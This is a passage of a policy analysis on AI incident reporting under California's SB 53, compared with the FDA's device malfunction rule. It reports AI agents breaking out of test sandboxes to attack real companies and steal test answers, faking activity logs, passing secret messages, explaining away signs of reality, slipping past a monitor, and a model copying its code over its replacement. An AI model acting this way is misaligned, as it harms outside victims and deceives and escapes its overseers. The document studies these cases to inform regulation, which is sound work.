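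SB 53 also has no counterpart to the FDA's presumption that a malfunction will recur. A developer that caught a model falsifying a log could argue that the behavior was a fluke, that it has since retrained the model, and that the incident therefore demonstrates no material increase in risk.

The word "increased" could also let developers leave repeat incidents unreported. The first time a model falsifies its logs, its developer learns something new about the risk. By the tenth time, the developer could say that it already knew about the problem and that the latest case doesn't show any further increase in risk. I doubt the legislature intended this reading, but the text doesn't exclude it. Under the FDA's rule, the tenth malfunction is as reportable as the first, though the manufacturer may be able to include it in a quarterly summary.

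A device malfunction can be reportable because it might kill one patient, but under SB 53, deception that might lead to ten deaths isn't reportable unless it also points to a risk of something much worse.

An incident must meet every condition of the deception clause to be reportable, whereas a malfunction is reportable under any one of the five circumstances that the FDA listed in 1995. The clause applies only if the model deceives its developer, subverts the developer's controls, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and increases catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 70 percent chance that an incident meets each of these four conditions. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24 percent (0.7^4). They aren't independent, but a company looking for a reason not to report could argue that any one of them is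 unmet.

Arnold and Llerena object that, without more information, a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or points to a greater danger. They think it makes little sense to require that information before a report, since reporting is supposed to produce it. The FDA's rule is easier to apply early, because a manufacturer has to send what it knows within 30 days and add the rest later. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to.

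SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep a record when they decide not to report an incident, and that may matter as much as the narrow definition. An FDA inspector can read a device manufacturer's file on such a decision and disagree with it, but SB 53 creates no inspectors. It does protect employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation, which gives the state some chance of learning about an incident that a company didn't report. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. A company that promised in its framework to document borderline cases would have to do so, but the law doesn't require that promise.

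### Harmless failures that the law leaves out

The most obvious gap is loss of control that injures nobody. If an AI agent openly copied itself to outside servers and kept running for a week after its developer tried to stop it, the developer would not have to report it as long as nobody was hurt.

SB 53 also would not require a report if a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, unless the theft resulted in death or bodily injury. That could happen years after the government started using the model.

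The deception clause also covers only deception of the developer. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its drug orders, and the agent hides its mistakes from the hospital's monitoring software. The clause wouldn't cover this, because the agent deceived a customer without subverting the developer's controls. A nurse who noticed could report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public but doesn't have to review them.

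The exemption for evaluations is easier to defend. Researchers try to get models to deceive them, sometimes thousands of times, and a duty to report every deception would overwhelm the state and discourage testing. The exemption is also fairly narrow, covering only evaluations designed to elicit this behavior. The reporting duty would still apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of its chemistry knowledge.

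The state might learn of some of these failures another way. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company could use this summary to describe an escape that hurt nobody. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to share information depends on a company's own assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all.

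### How the clause was added and narrowed

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. They published their report in June 2025. The next month Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, to follow their recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

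*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, contains the probable reasons for the deception clause. It quotes the experts' observation that governments in other fields collect reports of "medical complications, equipment malfunctions, near misses, and other unforeseen hazards," and their warning that capable AI systems may learn to deceive people and circumvent oversight. A model that deceives its monitors without hurting anyone is one such near miss.

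In one example from the analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker during testing to get past a CAPTCHA, and told the worker it was a person with impaired vision. In another, from an experiment, a model that was due to be replaced inserted its own code where the new version was supposed to go. Neither case would be reportable under the law as enacted, because GPT-4 deceived the worker rather than OpenAI, and researchers had set up the other case to look for such behavior.

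The July bill would have required more reporting than the final law. Developers would have had to report any case in which a model deceived them to subvert controls, unless it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior. They would not have had to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk. The bill also covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not it caused harm. The committee proposed adding a fifth kind of incident, the first time a model reached a danger threshold that its developer had set.

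Industry groups objected to much of this. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that companies could face investigations based on what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the legislature to remove "vague triggers" and allow more time for investigation. They added that a developer can't report incidents involving a model that another company has modified and now controls. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, described the reportable incidents as tightly defined.

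The final text gave the critics most of what they wanted. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for September 11, amendments made to address the opposition's concerns limited certain incidents to those that actually result in harm. The deception clause remained but gained its last condition, on catastrophic risk. The final text dropped the fifth kind of incident and a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which was the bill's closest equivalent to an FDA inspection. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

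The new condition narrowed the deception clause, but I don't think it made the clause any less vague. Whether a model deceived its developer is at least partly a factual question, which people can use logs to help answer. The new condition adds a forecast about whether the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of 50 deaths, and two honest experts could easily disagree about that.

Industry groups still objected that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days and that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error. Anthropic, which develops frontier models itself, supported the bill, arguing that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

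By late August 2026, OpenAI had announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for its ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI would probably have had to report this to the state under the fifth kind of incident in the committee's July proposal, but without that rule the company could choose whether to tell anyone.

### The Hugging Face breach

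An incident in July 2026 tested whether the deception clause worked in practice. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing in an environment without internet access. The models had found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

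Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered each condition that July:

- *Deception of the developer.* This was uncertain. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide this.
- *Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.* The incident arguably met this condition. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and had not designed the test to make them attack a real company.
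- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to show, because the incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, given the FDA's backlog of malfunction reports in the 1990s.

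Evidence of deception became stronger after Snow spoke. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is close to a textbook example of using deception to subvert monitoring. The case that this behavior shows increased catastrophic risk is weaker but not absurd. The models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and the statute lists both as ways a catastrophe could happen. It is unclear whether doing these things on a small scale demonstrates a greater risk of doing them on a large one.

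The breach also shows why it matters that SB 53 doesn't define when a developer "discovers" an incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. If the breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have counted its 15 days to report from July, while the state might have argued for an earlier date. The FDA's "any employee" standard avoids some of this dispute.

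Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI and the outside researchers it gave access to. The researchers learned far more than a short and plain statement would have contained, but they worked on OpenAI's terms. METR and its partner Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena want the state to require reports of model theft and loss of control even when there is no harm. They would allow more time to report less urgent events. They suggest requiring only a simple notice at first, and a fuller report later, when rapid reporting would hinder containing an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise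 urges California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Reports and enforcement so far

The public can't tell whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until 2027. Legislators seem to know little more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analyzed the bill, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the state received no reports in 2026, that could mean no incidents qualified or developers didn't report the ones that did, and without inspections it would be hard to know which.

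The state has acted against OpenAI over the breach itself. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company for more information about the security of its models. Bonta sued on November 16. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) both describe the central accusation as a lack of adequate safeguards, which is different from a failure to report. A subpoena can get the state far more detail than an incident report, but only after officials know there is something to investigate.

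### New York's RAISE Act

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in some ways. It set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

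As amended, the final RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena, and so does Illinois's SB 315. New York's law therefore covers harmless events only under the same deception clause. If a developer loses control of a model or has its weights stolen but nobody is injured, it has no more duty to report a critical safety incident in New York or Illinois than in California.

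## The FDA test applied to an AI incident

Nine days after OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth and a much fuller analysis.

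All four happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do without the safeguards against hacking that it adds to released models, so the models ran without them.

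| Model | What it did | Harm found | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorized access | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of live data, deleted records | July |
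| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Stolen credentials, access to a security company's live database | July |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real | Unauthorized access | July |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its records on July 23. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests that day, and the next day it identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The affected companies had not noticed the intrusions. The search missed one set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, which is conducting an independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

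So one developer's public disclosure led a second developer to find break-ins that neither it nor the victims had known about. A confidential report to a state office might not have done so.

Anthropic found no physical harm from the incidents. Companies had data exposed or deleted, but the incidents would count as malfunctions under the FDA's categories because nobody died or was seriously injured. No regulator has applied the FDA's test to them, and the malfunction rule doesn't cover general-purpose AI. This report applies the test itself to find out which parts would work for AI models.

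### Did the models malfunction?

Under the first half of the FDA's definition, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications. A pump, for example, has a specified flow rate. For Claude, at least three kinds of document could serve as the specification.

Anthropic publishes a constitution that explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. Breaking into a stranger's database is hard to reconcile with any such document. But following a constitution requires judgment, so whether a particular action violated it is more open to dispute than whether a device delivered its specified flow rate.

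A system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and known weaknesses, is more specific. Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of both problems it later identified in these incidents. It calls them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The weaknesses disclosed in a system card shouldn't count as part of the model's specification, because a developer could then argue that a reckless model was performing as described, much as a company can specify the share of tumors its software will miss.

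Oddly, the models did their job if judged by the task's instructions. Those instructions were to break into a target and find the hidden information, with no limit on where Claude could look.

Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had said they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought that belief was arguably reasonable. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

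One experiment helps explain the change. Researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence about 1 percent of the time. It could tell that the systems were real, but it explained the signs away once it had committed to a plan.

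The second half of the FDA's definition, which covers a device's failure to perform as intended, avoids much of the difficulty. A developer doesn't need to choose a governing document before saying whether it intended its model to break into uninvolved companies. Anthropic says that Claude should behave appropriately even when other layers of protection fail, and it considers the behavior misaligned. On that reading, the break-ins were malfunctions, including the one by the research model, which stopped only after breaking in.

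The six weeks between the two assessments would matter under a rule that covered only alignment failures, because Anthropic could have decided in July, in good faith, that it had nothing to report. The FDA's rule avoids this problem by letting a manufacturer explain the cause after reporting the malfunction.

### Was the test set up wrongly?

A developer might invoke the FDA's exclusion for malfunctions that result solely from user error. Here the developer, Anthropic, and its contractor, Irregular, were also the users. They left internet access on, told the models it was off, and never said which systems were off limits. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it was unable to abort its task, so a working way to quit might have prevented that incident.

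The setup clearly contributed, but it wasn't the only cause. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 test in simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. If the setup alone had caused the behavior, changing the model should have made little difference.

Better instructions would have helped only partly. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

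On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in a separate incident during its own testing, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. This incident did not involve the configuration mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic has since found that its own training probably contributed to the incident. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught the model to accept a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. A device maker that traced a fault to such a design choice would have little basis for blaming the user.

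### What does recurrence mean for a model?

A defibrillator may short-circuit because a worker positioned one wire badly, and the next unit might be fine. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so each copy has roughly the same tendency to misbehave in the same situation. A model can still respond differently to identical inputs, but all four Opus 4.7 runs in the table attacked the same company.

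The risk again has two parts:

chance of misbehavior per session = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model misbehaves in it

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July contained an incident, or about one in 23,500. The simulated replication suggests that Mythos 5 would misbehave in most cases once the situation arose. The incidents were rare mainly because the circumstances were rare, and a developer has little control over those circumstances after release. Under the presumption of recurrence, the company has to look past the low overall rate, which a developer could easily call negligible.

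It matters more for AI because so many copies of a model run at once. Suppose one session in a million creates such a situation, the model misbehaves in 30 percent of them, and customers run 10 million sessions a day. That would produce about three incidents a day. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The example still shows why a single case in testing can be worth reporting.

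The FDA also asks what the fault would do in similar devices, but its criteria for similarity don't transfer easily. AI models have no product codes, and a version number reveals little about how much the training changed. Anthropic's simulations allow a more direct comparison:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the recreated test | Attempt to leave the test environment during coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
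| Mythos 5 | About 80% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | About 30% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 looks like a different device from Mythos 5 in the coding tasks, but like a somewhat improved version of the same device in the recreated test. A regulator would do better to ask whether the later model still shows the particular fault than whether two models are generally similar. The comparison should also include earlier models, since Sonnet 4.6, an older model than Mythos 5, tried to leave the test environment in 70 percent of its coding runs.

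These rates are less reliable than they look, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic can't be sure how they would behave in a real system, or how much of the 30 percent reflects an unconvincing simulation. A device maker that drops a hundred pumps on a concrete floor doesn't have this problem, because pumps can't recognize that they are being tested.

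### What would a recurrence cause?

An exact repeat of any of the four incidents would expose or damage a company's data, which rarely kills anyone.

But chance played a large part in who was affected. Anyone could have installed the package that Mythos 5 published. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The repository removed the package within an hour. The research model scanned thousands of targets before it found a way into one. The next victim of either model could be a hospital or a water company. Serious injury is therefore possible, and the chance is perhaps more than remote, but few people would call it likely.

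The answer also depends on what access the model has and who is watching it. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It could therefore argue that a recurrence in a released product would do little harm, much as a pump maker might argue that an alarm would bring a nurse. Either argument holds only if the safeguard works. But some partners, as well as testers, use Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

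Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. If a company used this monitor to decide not to report, the faulty model's own reasoning could have skewed the decision.

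The same caution applies to the research model's decision to stop. When researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack in most cases, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Does the rule reach tests and internal models?

The FDA's malfunction rule applies to devices that a manufacturer markets. All four incidents happened in the kind of test that Anthropic runs before release, and one involved a research model. A rule for marketed products, read narrowly, might cover none of them.

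The FDA's treatment of similar devices would close much of this gap, since it can make the failure of a device sold only abroad reportable if a similar device is sold in the United States. By the same logic, a failure in an early version of Opus 4.6 would count because the finished version is on sale. Anthropic describes the research model as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capabilities, so its failure might count too. The gap would remain for models much more capable than anything on sale, whose failures a regulator would most want to be warned about.

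If Anthropic became aware of the first three incidents on July 24, its public disclosure on July 30 fell within both FDA deadlines. A 30-day report would have been due on August 23, and a five-work-day report, which the FDA requires for urgent dangers, on July 31. But the record of the Opus 4.6 incident had existed since January. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

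| Model | Did it fail to perform as intended? | Would a repeat be likely to cause death or serious injury? | Would a rule for marketed products apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Probably, though Anthropic has studied it less | Doubtful | Only through the released version |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Doubtful | Arguably, as Anthropic later released it |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Uncertain, since anyone could have installed the package | Arguably, for the same reason |
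| Research model | Yes | Uncertain, since it scanned thousands of targets | Only if Mythos 5 counts as similar |

A cautious manufacturer would report the Mythos 5 incident and probably the research model's. Another could report none of the four, keep a signed explanation on file, and have a respectable case. The definition of malfunction and the presumption of recurrence transfer fairly well to AI, but the requirement of likely death or serious injury does not, because the harm from a general-purpose model depends so much on where it is used.

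### What AI policy authors take from other industries

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was one of the earlier detailed proposals. Dixon and Frase could find no significant US legislation on the subject at the time. They proposed mandatory reporting for some incidents, voluntary reporting for others, and a channel for the public. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.

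The best evidence offered for a mandate came from New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system covered only the most serious events, so the 63-fold difference exaggerates the effect of the mandate.

Dixon and Frase's proposal had a harm trigger because it defined an AI incident as an event in which somebody experienced tangible or intangible harm. The four Claude incidents would probably qualify because of the exposed data, but a break-in that failed at the last step would not.

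Wei and Heim (2025) include near misses in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They studied nine safety-critical industries and found that much of the learning comes from near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

Wei and Heim also found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn and hold companies responsible. A pilot who fears losing a license won't describe a mistake to the agency that issues it. The US aviation system for voluntary reports therefore sends them to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975, but when the railroads copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt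 that AI developers, who compete fiercely and guard technical details, would do much better.

The malfunction rule is unusual by these standards because it is mandatory, covers failures that hurt nobody, and sends the reports to the regulator. The conflict is softened because companies can be punished for failing to report, but a report does not count as an admission of fault. That protection is limited, since the FDA can still act on what it learns. An AI developer watching California sue OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach might conclude that disclosing failures is risky, even though the suit concerns safeguards rather than reporting.

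In 2025, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposed initially requiring companies to report only severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Reporting lesser events would be voluntary. Companies that reported promptly would have some protection from penalties unless they had been willfully negligent. The regulator could expand the requirement as it gained experience.

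The FDA's device program has been cited as a successful mixture of mandatory and voluntary reporting, but voluntary reports make up well under 1 percent of MAUDE, its database. If AI reporting followed the same pattern, nearly all of the government's information would come from developers, so the wording of the mandate would matter far more than the design of the public reporting form.

Wei and Heim's inclusion of near misses can be reconciled with Gailmard's narrow mandate, because a rule can cover only a narrow kind of conduct and still apply whether or not that conduct hurt anyone.

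### Objections to a malfunction rule for AI

**AI has no agreed specification.** A regulator can't say that a model departed from its specifications if the developer never wrote any, or wrote ones that nobody can test. Companies also exploit vague reporting requirements. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that denied defects were safety-related when the requirements were unclear. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same defects.

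A rule doesn't need a complete specification, though. It can list a few things that no developer intends, such as entering a computer system without the owner's permission. Whether the owner gave permission is usually a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on the developer's constitution or on what the model believed. But such a list leaves out failures nobody thought to include.

AI developers can only guess whether a failure would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred. A pump maker can draw on decades of experience with interrupted infusions, but nobody has comparable data on AI agents that escape their test environments. SB 53's deception clause has the same weakness.

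This is largely right, and it is a reason to rely less on the forecast. The rule could require a report of the most serious kinds of conduct as soon as they occur. For other conduct, reporting could depend on what the model could reach with the access its developer gives it. That still calls for judgment, but engineers can check a list of permissions more easily than a prediction.

**The recipient would get more reports than it could handle.** The FDA already struggles with two million device reports a year, and AI models produce far more records than devices do. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for closer review. If a rule required a report for every flagged transcript, that one search could produce more than four times as many reports as the FDA receives in a year.

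The same search found only four confirmed incidents of this severity, so the burden depends almost entirely on whether the rule covers suspicions or confirmed conduct. A developer could also describe repeated cases in one report, as long as it gave the number, so the four Opus 4.7 runs would need only one report. Gailmard and colleagues add that a regulator can't interpret any count without knowing how much people use the model, so each report should also include the number of comparable sessions the company searched.

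**Firms might stop looking.** Anthropic found these incidents because it chose to search. A developer that expected a penalty for each discovery might search less or keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies sometimes deliberately document less when they fear their documents will be used against them in court. The danger is greater with AI than with devices because a hospital usually notices when a pump stops, but the companies that Claude broke into noticed nothing. No outside complaint would have revealed the incidents if the developer had not searched.

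Protecting developers from penalties when they report promptly would help, especially if the protection covered old incidents they found by searching their own records. It wouldn't be enough by itself, because a developer that never searches faces no penalty in the first place. The law would also have to make developers keep and review records of what their agents do. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is feasible, since it reviewed 141,006 runs in about a day, though its first search missed an incident. The hardest of these questions is how much searching to require, and the device rule offers little help because it starts from complaints made by other people.

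### A draft trigger

The following wording tries to keep the parts of the FDA test that worked in the exercise:

> A developer must report any case in which its AI model enters or alters an outside computer system without the owner's permission. It must also report any case in which the model evades a control or continues after being told to stop, if the same conduct could cause serious harm with the greatest access the developer gives that model or a similar one. Both duties apply in testing, internal use and public release, even if the conduct hurt nobody and no matter whose mistake allowed it. Neither applies if a test was designed to elicit the conduct and the effects stayed inside the test.

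The first sentence contains no forecast. The second keeps the presumption of recurrence but replaces "likely" with "could", because "likely" would let a developer dismiss most of these cases. The third removes the exclusion for user error and the limit to marketed products.

| Case | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The four Claude incidents | Yes, once the developer finds them |
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Yes |
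| A model keeps running for a week after its developer tries to stop it | Yes, if it could do serious harm with the access it has |
| A hospital's AI agent hides its mistakes from the hospital's monitoring software | Yes, if the developer learns of it |
| A model tries to leave a sealed environment in a test designed to tempt it | No |
| A model tries to enter an outside company's system and fails | Only if it also evaded a control or disobeyed an order to stop |
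| A thief copies a model's weights | No |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | No |

Omitting failed break-ins is uncomfortable, because they may differ from reportable ones only by luck or a good password. Including attempts would catch more early warnings but would require a definition of "attempt" that excludes a model only checking whether a website is online. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets, so a rule that treated each scan as an attempt would count one incident as thousands.

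Theft of a model's weights needs its own rule because the model hasn't malfunctioned. Bad medical output, such as missing a tumor, is better measured as an error rate. The draft could also miss a product that is dangerous even when it works as intended, just as the malfunction rule missed morcellators.

The first sentence also covers some incidents in which the model didn't misbehave. If a criminal used a model to break into a bank, the developer would have to report the break-in once it knew, even though the model had followed its user's orders. A legislature could exclude intrusions that a user deliberately ordered, but it would have to word the exclusion carefully, because Anthropic's instructions had also ordered Claude to break into something.
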